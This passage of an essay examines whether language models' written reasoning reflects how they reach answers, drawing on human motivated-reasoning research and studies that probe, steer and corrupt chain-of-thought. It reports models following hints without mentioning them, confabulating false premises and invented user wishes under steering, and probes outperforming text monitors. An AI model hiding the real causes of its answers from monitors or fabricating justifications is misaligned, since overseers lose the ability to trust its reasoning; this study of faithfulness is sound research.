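Other experiments give evidence that desire bends people's judgment. Before publishing her 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous to women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Heavy and light consumers did not differ among men, for whom the article predicted no danger. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the danger as serious.

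This result follows the logic of Schopenhauer's bookkeepers and adds a control group. The errors favour what the reasoner would like to be true, and the bias disappears when the reasoner has nothing at stake. Kunda thought people can believe what they want only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral onlooker, which they do by searching their memories and weighing the evidence in a biased way. A rival explanation is that a woman who has drunk coffee for years in good health has some evidence of her own against a serious danger, but less against a mild one that she might not have noticed.

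Jonathan Haidt's work on moral judgment is often cited alongside Kunda's but makes a different claim. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt argued that moral judgments usually come from quick intuition and that reasoning follows, more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge weighing a case. In one of his stories, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemn them and cite the risk of inbreeding or emotional harm. When the interviewer points out that the story rules out both, many drop those reasons but still condemn the pair, and some admit they cannot explain why.

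In Schopenhauer's example of the man with a scruple, the danger is removed but the moral objection remains. Haidt's interviewers instead try to remove the professed reason and see whether the verdict changes. People often keep their verdict, which suggests that it did not depend on the reason. However, they may not believe that the affair did no harm, in which case they still have their reason. An intuition is also different from a wish, and people who condemn the siblings gain nothing by it. Haidt's evidence therefore bears on whether the verdict comes before the reasoning, and hardly at all on whether self-interest distorts the reasoning.

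### How well people can report their own choices

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, deny that the stocking experiment shows an unconscious influence. The shoppers examined the pairs from left to right. If they preferred each new pair to the one before whenever it seemed no worse, they would always end up choosing the rightmost, because the pairs were identical. They would then be judging by quality, as they said, and position would matter only because it set the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, a choice nobody would claim was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

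This objection defends the shoppers' honesty better than their accuracy. They wrongly believed that one pair was superior, and they denied that position made any difference, although under the supposed rule they would have chosen the left-most pair if they had started from the right. Still, the objection shows that "the real reason" is ambiguous, because a person can report the consideration they acted on and omit whatever made it look strong. The written comparison that favoured the Birch kettle because it came first on the list has the same structure. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related point that introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, not the causes that set it off, so the stocking case tests it on the wrong thing.

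Newell and Shanks also set conditions for any test of what people know about their decisions. Researchers should ask immediately, before people forget, and ask about information that bears on the choice. They should provide the same cues that were present when people made the choice, and avoid pressure towards a respectable answer. Newell and Shanks applied these conditions to three large bodies of research and found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences. According to Dewey's review, *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, their 2023 book, *Open Minded*, goes further and argues that much of the evidence fails to replicate.

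Other researchers have measured directly how much people know. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes such as size or kitchen quality. In the standard model of such choices, a home's value to a person is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

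where each x is the home's score on one attribute and each w is the weight that the person gives to it. The researchers estimated each person's weights from the choices, allowing for common short cuts such as attending to one attribute only. They then asked people what weights they thought they had used. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, use the figure of 0.80 as a human yardstick for language models.

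A paid observer who saw all of a person's choices was worse at working out the weights than the person was. People's own reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' estimates did for homes, and five times as much for films. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's view that people know their own reasons no better than an onlooker does. The result surprised specialists too. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

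The task made it easier for people to report accurately, because a table listed everything that could matter and the instructions told them to notice how they were choosing. Hidden influences are harder to report. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (2025), by Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 727 people did tasks that induced 11 classic biases, then judged how much each had swayed them. The correlation between their judgments and the actual influence was between 0.3 and 0.45. That is well above zero, but even 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

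This evidence does not refute Schopenhauer's claim that people discover what they want by watching how they respond. The participants reported their weights after making 100 choices, and they had felt how strongly each home attracted them, which no observer could. Schopenhauer allowed for such feelings. To refute him, people would have to report their weights accurately before making any choices, and without drawing on similar past choices.

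### Reasons that come true afterwards

Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that instincts, habits and social norms produce much of what people do, without any belief or desire that would justify it. People then work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and adopt them. Schopenhauer and Jones assumed that the true motive exists before the false reason covers it up, but on Cushman's account there was often no such motive.

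Cushman's example is an infant who crawls to a ledge and pulls back by instinct. The infant had no belief that heights are dangerous but can now form one by rationalising the retreat, and the belief is true, because the instinct evolved in response to real falls. Cushman therefore calls rationalisation a useful fiction. It misstates why the person acted, but it makes the information in instinct and habit available to later reasoning.

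There is good evidence that people adopt such reasons. People who choose between a toaster and a radio that they value about equally later value the chosen one more. Experimenters have also tricked people into thinking they had subliminally chosen between holidays in Greece and Thailand. Those who believed they had picked Greece came to like it more, although they had picked nothing. So "I prefer Greece" can be false when someone first gives it as an explanation, yet still lead them to book Greece next time. These results also support the suspicion that the feelings in Schopenhauer's stories were new.

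It is less certain whether rationalisation is useful. Cushman grants that if an action was a mistake, rationalising it spreads the mistake into a person's beliefs. Thomas and Sarnecka reply that rationalisation sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it extracts truths. In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, Chater takes a more radical view than Cushman. He argues that the search for a true self beneath one's explanations is futile because the inner depth is an illusion.

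### Lack of access and distortion by a wish

*Self-Knowledge* (Wilson and Dunn, 2004) distinguishes two obstacles to knowing oneself. Some things stay out of awareness because a person is motivated to keep them out. If Kunda is right, the caffeine drinkers misjudged an article because they wanted it to be wrong. Other things are inaccessible whether or not the person would mind knowing them. The patient P.S. confabulated because the cause of the action never reached the part of the brain that produced the explanation.

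An experimenter can separate these cases by changing what a person stands to gain. Errors that come from lack of access should stay the same, and an onlooker with no stake should make them too, as did the students who had never read the passage about the crib. Errors that come from a wish should grow with the stakes and change direction when the person's interest does. The same test applies to a language model whose explanation leaves out a hint in the question, but researchers must first establish what, if anything, the model is disposed to favour.

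Kunda's experiment concerns whether a motive distorts people's judgment, not whether they conceal the motive. A caffeine drinker might fail to mention her interest out of vanity, or for the same ordinary reason that the shoppers failed to mention position. To show that vanity was responsible, an experiment would have to compare a shameful motive with a harmless one that influenced the choice equally, and find that people left out the shameful one more often.

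## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

Schopenhauer claimed that advisers with a stake in a matter decide before they consider it, but he could observe only the finished advice. Researchers can check the timing in a language model by looking for the answer in its activations before it writes any reasoning. They can also delete or rewrite the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

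These experiments suggest that models often settle easy questions before writing anything, and that their answers to harder questions depend heavily on the written steps. However, several of the methods can make an answer look settled when it isn't, or the reverse.

### Reading the answer before the first step

Cox and colleagues tested five small chat models, none of them trained as a reasoning model. They used Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima; whether a statement fitted a description of, say, three books on a shelf; whether an action was socially acceptable; and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Every prompt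 contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

The researchers took the activations at that last colon from 500 training questions per task and computed the direction w, the "yes" average minus the "no" average. They then scored each of 500 new questions by how closely its activations x pointed along w:

s = cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

They did this at every layer and reported the best one, which flatters the scores a little. These are the AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

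| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |

The probe scored above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations. On anachronisms and social acceptability, it almost perfectly predicted which answer the model would give several sentences later.

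Logical deduction is the exception. Cox and colleagues note that written reasoning helps most on this task, so the models probably work out the answer while writing. This explanation fits Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy rose from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent with written reasoning, but not Gemma 2 2B, which has the weakest probe in the table and gained nothing from writing (62.4 per cent without, 62.2 with). When the researchers replaced Gemma 2 2B's reasoning with an ellipsis, it changed only 2 per cent of its answers on the task. The two smaller Qwen models, which have the next weakest probes, changed none.

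So a weak probe does not show that the reasoning produced the answer. The question remains in the text, and a model can compute its answer from the question at the last moment, when the text calls for one. In that case nothing need be readable at the colon, and yet the reasoning makes no difference. (The ellipsis test used only 50 questions per model and task, all of which the model had originally got right, so the exact percentages are rough.)

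Cox and colleagues passed the direction w through the part of the model that turns activations into words, to see what w represents. Many of the results were gibberish, but they included "impossible" for anachronisms, and "unacceptable" and "prohibited" for social questions. They conclude that the probe probably detects a general concept such as implausibility, rather than a representation that the answer will be "no". These are nearly the same when the question is whether a sentence is plausible, because the answer for an implausible sentence is "no".

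Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found early signals in reasoning models too, this time of which action the model would choose. Their models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, had to decide whether to make a tool call, which is a request to another program, for example to look up the weather. Just before the first word of reasoning, a probe predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks. The signal weakened about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning and then recovered. The early prediction matched the one at the end more than 80 per cent of the time, so the reasoning may have changed a minority of the choices.

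Reasoning models also seem to decide early whether to comply with a request or refuse it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined this choice in four models. A very short opening of the reasoning usually fixed the decision, and most of what followed did not change it.

### Pushing the answer the other way

A probe can predict an answer from information the model never uses. Cox and colleagues therefore took questions that each model had answered correctly and pushed its activations towards the opposite answer while it wrote. They added αw at every position after the prompt, varying the strength α in steps of 2 from −20 (towards "no") to 20 (towards "yes"). For comparison, they pushed the activations with equal strength along a random direction r at right angles to w.

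Pushing along w flipped more answers than pushing along the random direction r for every model and task. Random pushes also flipped answers, and as they grew stronger, the share flipped generally levelled off at around 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. The difference between the two directions was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes disturbed them less.

In one question, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, it stated a true premise and correctly answered that the sentence was implausible. When steered towards "yes" with α = 8, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and called the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning the invention of a false premise that would justify the steered answer. In other cases the premises stayed true but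 the conclusion contradicted them. For example, a steered model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall. It repeated this, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows the model's reasoning ability is intact, since it takes some skill to choose a falsehood that supports the required conclusion. That is reasonable for the Messi case, but such cases are a minority. Another language model sorted the flipped answers for them. In a random sample of 200, it labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as true premises with a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 as false premises with a conclusion that did not follow. It judged the remaining 5 sound. Many of the steered models were confused, and more so as the steering grew stronger.

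The push also continued through the whole text, including the words of the final answer, so it may have biased the answer directly. The experiment shows that a direction found before the reasoning can influence the answer, but not that the model's state before the reasoning normally does so. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the answer begins.

In an appendix, they repeated the work on a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and found much weaker effects. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering flipped hardly more answers than a random push did. They suspect that training a model to reason makes its answer depend more on what it writes. Their steering method may also not suit this model.

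Esakkiraja and colleagues steered reasoning models, and their strongest push reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of tool-call decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and whether the push was towards or away from a tool call. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case the user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Unsteered, Qwen3-4B wrote that it could not play songs. Steered towards a tool call, it wrote that the request was about playing music, but then treated the volume control as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100.

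More often, the steered model made something up. In one set of tasks, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool. In 53 of those cases, both judges found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call.

This resembles the split-brain patient P.S., who explained a choice whose cause had never reached the half of his brain that produced speech. In both cases the researchers arranged the cause, so the experiment shows what these models write when something shifts their choice, but not how often that happens in ordinary use. The written reasoning also seems to have had some effect. The strongest push towards a tool call reversed 62 per cent of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first and 29 per cent when it answered directly. The reasoning may have helped to produce the reversals, or the longer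 text may just have given the push more chances to act.

### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level problems in biology, chemistry and physics.

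They tried to predict each final answer from only the first part of the reasoning, in three ways. One was a probe that combines the activations h_t of all the tokens so far, giving each a learned weight a_t:

z = Σ_t a_t W h_t

Here W converts activations into a score for each of the four options. Probes that read a single token, such as those used in the yes-or-no experiments, did barely better than chance on this task. The second way was to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately. The third was to show the unfinished text to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ask whether the text had reached an answer yet.

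On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the beginning, long before the text revealed the answer. On the science problems, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on recall and 0.012 on science, where 0 means that they rose at the same rate. The contrast between the two tasks was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning lagged behind its answer even on the science problems.

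Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90 per cent at the first step and remained steady. On a question about the programming language Python, however, the probe first favoured an answer that would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent as the model considered the options. At step 38 the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed.

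Boppana and colleagues also counted how often the text reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation. When the probe was confident throughout, this happened in 2.0 per cent of steps, compared with 4.5 per cent in other responses. Written doubt is therefore a rough guide to whether the answer is still open, but a twofold difference falls short of the abstract's statement that these moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe. The written reconsideration sometimes came before the shift and sometimes after it, and the pattern depended on the model and on how the researchers set the thresholds.

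What counts as easy depends on the model. On the same recall questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance, and its answer became readable mostly in the second half of its reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise attributes larger models' better results mainly to a strong leaning towards the right answer before the first step. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5.5 wrote no reasoning and could still do about half of the tasks that take a person three minutes. Redwood estimates that this task length doubles roughly every year (373 days, with a 95 per cent interval from 167 to 691). If that continues, models will settle more questions before they write anything.

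When a model is about to name an option midway through its reasoning, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name. Researchers probing at that point may mistake this information for a decision, a risk they don't face when probing at the start. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this with artificial puzzles that had several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6 per cent of the time. At the same point, a probe for the final answer was right 22.1 per cent of the time, where chance was 18.6 per cent.

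The early answers to recall questions pass this check. When Han and colleagues used MMLU questions and a different model, Qwen3-8B, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option to be named, and it was readable before the text had mentioned any option. On questions that the model went on to get wrong, the probe predicted the model's own wrong answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct one 11.5 per cent, so it was not just detecting the correct answer from the question. An answer that can be read early can still change, though, as the Python question shows.

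### What the figure of 61.9 per cent measures

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, followed the answer step by step in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step t they converted the activations into a probability for the correct answer, and counted the model as committed (b_t = 1) if that probability was above 0.3. They also recorded whether the text had stated the correct answer by then (c_t = 1). Their score is the share of the T steps on which the two agree:

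A = (1/T) Σ_t 1[b_t = c_t]

The average was 61.9 per cent, ranging from 91.6 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on a set of knowledge questions to 4.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems. In 58.0 per cent of the mismatches that Li and colleagues classified, the text continued while the probability of the answer barely changed. Much of that text seems to have been unnecessary, since replacing it changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Cutting the reasoning off at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at random.

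The score measures when the model reaches its answer, so it does not show that 61.9 per cent of the reasoning is faithful. A model that reaches its answer early and then gives its true reasons will score badly. The score also misses commitment to wrong answers, because a model firmly committed to one counts as uncommitted.

Some of the detailed results are also puzzling. On the same knowledge questions, the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 scored 89.5 and 89.7 per cent, but the 14-billion version scored 19.3. It seems unlikely that only the middle-sized model reaches its answers out of step with its text, so something incidental, such as how it phrases answers, may be affecting the measure. Only 1.4 per cent of the classifications were for an answer that was settled at least two steps before the text stated it, the pattern one would most expect from a model that decides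 first and reasons afterwards. The tests on replaced and shortened text are better evidence than the headline figure that some reasoning is superfluous.

Li and colleagues also report that agreement was lower where written reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning on hard questions is more genuine, but the correlation depends heavily on the planning problems and is no longer significant when they compare ranks instead of raw values.

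### When the written steps carry the computation

A language model has a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs a longer chain of intermediate results than the layers can provide, the model has to write some of them down and read them back. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that written steps extend what a transformer can compute. Garcia (2026) points out in *The Last Word Often Wins* that the proof does not establish that a given model uses its steps this way.

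The artificial puzzles of Han and colleagues provide a close to pure case of written reasoning producing an answer rather than justifying one already settled. Llama 3.1 8B got 17.8 per cent right when it had to answer at once, which is what guessing would give, and 51.1 per cent when it could write its reasoning first. This comparison doesn't rely on a probe, so the result can't be explained by a probe failing to detect an answer that was already present. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7 per cent of the puzzles with written reasoning, and a probe for its answer did no better than chance before that reasoning began.

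Models can also choose an action late in their reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined models that decide whether to act or hold back. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe for one such decision did about as well as a text-only predictor, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.68. At the end, the probe's AUC was 0.976. The tool-call decisions could be read before the first word of reasoning, so the type of decision alone does not determine when it becomes readable.

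Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the step at which an answer becomes settled. They took questions on which written reasoning clearly helped, and left out those that the model could answer correctly without it. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence i, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence p_i. The gain from each sentence is then

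Δ_i = p_i − p_{i−1}

and they call the sentence with the largest gain the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS 20B the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to arrive suddenly. Before that point the model often held one or more other answers with some confidence and then dropped them. Afterwards the text went on hedging and rechecking, but the answer hardly moved.

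Even on questions that require written reasoning, then, models write some of the text after the answer is settled. How much they write after that point depends strongly on the model. The answer was settled after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning in Google's Gemma 4, and after 43 to 68 per cent in GPT-OSS 20B. Only the reasoning after that point is post hoc, since the earlier part works out the answer.

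### Deleting and corrupting the steps

In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or planted mistakes in it, and found that answers depended on the reasoning more in some models and tasks than in others. Later researchers have run many variations of this test. In one, Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and in another they made small edits so that it supported the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the lowest and highest share of changed answers among their five models.

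| Task | Reasoning removed | Reasoning reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The models hardly needed their reasoning to answer questions about anachronisms, yet they gave the wrong answer more than half the time when presented with an argument for it. Their first answer was settled only in the sense that they would have given it without that argument, much as a person can make up their mind and still be open to persuasion.

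Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in the reasoning of GPT-OSS 20B on competition mathematics. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers in the text up to the commitment boundary, the model still gave its original answer in 61 per cent of runs. When they changed the same share after the boundary, it did so in 95 per cent. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent. This supports the view that the early steps determine the answer, although the comparison is not quite even, because the model still had all the early reasoning intact when the changes came after the boundary, but had only the damaged text when they came before it.

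Garcia found a more general flaw in such tests. Many of them use worked solutions that end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a model may copy that line. On school arithmetic problems, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the answer line but kept the rest of the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, so the last third had seemed crucial mainly because it contained the answer.

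Garcia also left the reasoning correct and made only the answer line wrong. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line between 63 and 100 per cent of the time, a model with 14 billion did so 30 per cent of the time, and one with 32 billion did so 1 per cent of the time. But when the models wrote their own reasoning, probes found an early fixed answer in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. A small model may therefore use the steps to compute its answer when it writes them, but not use them when given a finished solution. The results of Scalena and colleagues may have a similar problem, because if the sentence at the boundary states the answer, changing a number there can change the answer itself.

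Deleting single steps can mislead in the opposite direction. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that removing or changing one step had little effect even when the step was important, because the model could recover the answer from the others. A model that can do without any one step may therefore still need some of them.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted wrong steps, invented mathematical facts, random characters or paragraphs from Wikipedia into the reasoning of nine reasoning models, then let them continue. They used only problems that all nine could solve. The models nearly always recovered, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check", though some interruptions more than tripled the length of the reasoning. Recovery was more likely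 in larger models and when the interruption came late. When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content, the models expressed less doubt and solved fewer problems, which is evidence that the particular words matter.

Other studies found weaker recovery. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 models and found that small models lost 50 to 60 per cent of their accuracy after a planted arithmetic error, while larger models lost much less. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that models could recognise an unhelpful thought when asked about it, but struggled to recover when the same thought appeared in their own reasoning. Short irrelevant thoughts distracted larger models more than smaller ones. The good recoveries came in a very favourable setting, where models continued their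 own, mostly correct reasoning on problems they were known to be able to solve.

It is also unclear whether a model should follow its reasoning when somebody has planted a mistake in it. Suppose the planted mistake is 7 × 8 = 54 and the model still gives the right total. Under the swap tests this is unfaithful, because the answer does not follow from the steps. But the user wants the right total, and Cox and colleagues note that giving it is arguably the better behaviour. If the model corrects the multiplication in writing, the reasoning is sound as well. If it doesn't mention the mistake, the text is a poor record of how the model got its answer, but there is no reason to suspect a hidden motive.

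### Early answers and early wants

A model may reach an answer early just by recognising an error. In the example of the man with the iPhone at Iwo Jima, it can recognise the anachronism on reading the sentence and then write that iPhones did not exist in 1945. This reasoning is post hoc, but it may also be the true reason for the answer, as with the kettle that cost half as much. Nothing in the iPhone example suggests that the model favours one answer over the other because it serves some other goal.

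In Schopenhauer's terms, recognising an anachronism is work for the intellect. When a probe finds the answer before the reasoning is written, it has usually found a quick judgment about the facts, which a slower written explanation then follows. Schopenhauer described a different order, in which a want comes first and judgment follows. The experiments would support his claim about advisers only if the early answer changed with what the model was disposed to favour while the facts of the question stayed the same, and almost none of them varies what the model is disposed to favour.

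Refusals and tool calls are closer to Schopenhauer's case, because they are choices about what to do, and training gives models standing tendencies in both. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that letting models reason mostly made them more compliant or more cautious in general, and did not consistently make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. That looks more like a disposition than a judgment of each case. But the paper also points out that some requests are so clear that a model can properly decide at once. If a model immediately refuses to help with a bomb and then writes that bombs kill people, that is probably why it refused.

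Schopenhauer would expect the answer to come early when the adviser has a lot to gain. In these experiments, the best predictor of an early answer is how easy the question is for the model, and the model family also matters a lot. Ease has nothing to do with what the adviser stands to gain, and even a disinterested expert answers easy questions at once and has to work through hard ones.

On hard questions, a model's reasoning resembles Schopenhauer's account of how the intellect works out means. A person may already want to be rich, but their choice of investment depends on the sums. If a language model has anything like a lasting drive, that drive could likewise be present while the answer is still open. Every written step could be necessary, and the reasoning could still serve an end that the text never mentions. So the evidence that models often need their reasoning counts against the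 claim that the decision always comes first, but leaves open whether there is a drive behind the reasoning.

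## What stated reasons leave out

A model's answer can depend on every step of its written reasoning and also on something the reasoning never mentions. To look for such a cause, researchers ask the model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model picks the hinted answer only when the hint is there, the hint helped cause the answer. The researchers can then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Schopenhauer's man with a scruple went through much the same test by accident, when the danger passed but his moral objection remained.

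The survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes two experiments of this kind by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023). In one, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was (a). The model then chose (a) for a new question too, and wrote a convoluted argument for it. In the other, the race and gender of the characters determined the model's guess, but its explanation cited different details. The survey suggests this may be the beginning of self-deception. The experiments don't show self-deception, because a model with no access to the cause of its answer would write the same thing.

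Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic later gave reasoning models hints that pointed to wrong answers. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news report on their 2025 paper, the hints swayed the models, but the models frequently didn't mention the hints in their chains of thought.

### Three hints and three kinds of response

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) combined this design with probes. They used three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-4B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-8B. The multiple-choice questions came from four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), science (ARC-Challenge), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and algebra word problems (AQuA). They took 1,000 questions from ARC-Challenge and 4,000 from each of the others.

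The hints came in three kinds. One added a sentence saying that an expert had indicated a certain answer. Another made it look as if the model had given that answer earlier in the conversation, and asked it to explain its reasoning. The third put the answer's letter in a tag labelled "correct-choice", as though an answer key had leaked into the file. For every question, the hint named each option in turn.

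Write h for the hinted option, ans_h for the model's answer with the hint, and ans_⊥ for its answer without one. Nearly all responses then fall into three categories:

- Motivated: ans_⊥ ≠ h and ans_h = h
- Resistant: ans_⊥ ≠ h and ans_h = ans_⊥
- Aligned: ans_⊥ = h and ans_h = h

On one of the science questions, Qwen-3-8B answered A without a hint. When the tag named B, it switched to B and argued for B without mentioning the tag, so the response was classed as motivated. If the tag had named A and the model had answered A, the response would have been classed as aligned, because the model would have given that answer anyway. If the tag had named C and the model had stayed with A, the response would have been classed as resistant. "Motivated" here describes a pattern of answers and doesn't imply that the model wanted anything.

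Mirtaheri and Belkin found few switches to options that the hint did not name. There would have been many if the models had switched only because adding any text to a prompt can change a borderline answer. Random sampling did not cause the switches either, since the software always picked the most probable token.

The supposed earlier answer produced the most motivated responses, and the tag produced the fewest. Models resisted most often on algebra and gave way much more often on common sense. Gemma, the smallest of the three, gave way more than the others. The models' defence of the supposed earlier answer resembles the volunteers' defence of a photograph they had not chosen. In both cases, someone presents subjects with a choice as if they had made it and asks for their reasons. But the request itself may account for part of the effect, because a model asked to explain an answer may take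 this as an instruction to defend it.

### What the activations add

For the expert and tag hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin discarded every response whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They then compared how well a monitor and a probe could tell motivated responses from aligned ones. The two kinds of response look alike from outside because the model ends up choosing the hinted option in both. The monitor, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, was given the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, as well as a description of the hint.

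Their probe is more flexible than one that measures activations along a single direction. It scores a new case by its similarity to cases whose category is known, and computes the similarity of two sets of activations x and x′ as

K(x, x′) = exp(−(1/L) √((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)))

Training adjusts the matrix M to give the most weight to the differences that are most useful for predicting the category. L sets how fast similarity falls with distance.

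The probe, applied before the model wrote anything, separated motivated from aligned responses about as well as the monitor did with the full response. At the end of the reasoning, the probe outperformed the monitor by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a narrower one for Llama. The early probe's AUC for distinguishing motivated responses from both other categories was between 0.65 and 0.82, well above chance but far from reliable. In the science question, the monitor classified answer B as not motivated by the tag, while the probe gave it a score of 0.954, where 1 means motivated.

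The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled responses to the same kind of hint, while the monitor had no such training. A larger monitor might also have caught more. It is also unclear what the early probe detects. By definition, a motivated response differs from an aligned one only in that the model would have answered differently without the hint. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that the hint conflicts with the option the model already leans towards, without detecting anything like a decision to follow the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features cause the behaviour.

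Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained a probe to recover which option the hint had named. For Qwen on the general knowledge questions with the expert hint, a probe at layer 20 was right 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing in the middle, then rose to 95 per cent by the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, even though the text never mentions it.

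That is plausible, but the hint could still have influenced the middle of the reasoning despite the dip, because it remains in the prompt and later layers can retrieve it through attention. The rise at the end also doesn't show that the hint decided the answer, since the hinted option was highly readable at that point even in responses that rejected it.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

Ordinary questions don't contain planted hints, so the researchers could have created the problem these experiments found. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for omitted causes without adding any. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", in which one answer has to be yes and the other no. Fifteen models reasoned step by step and answered each question ten times.

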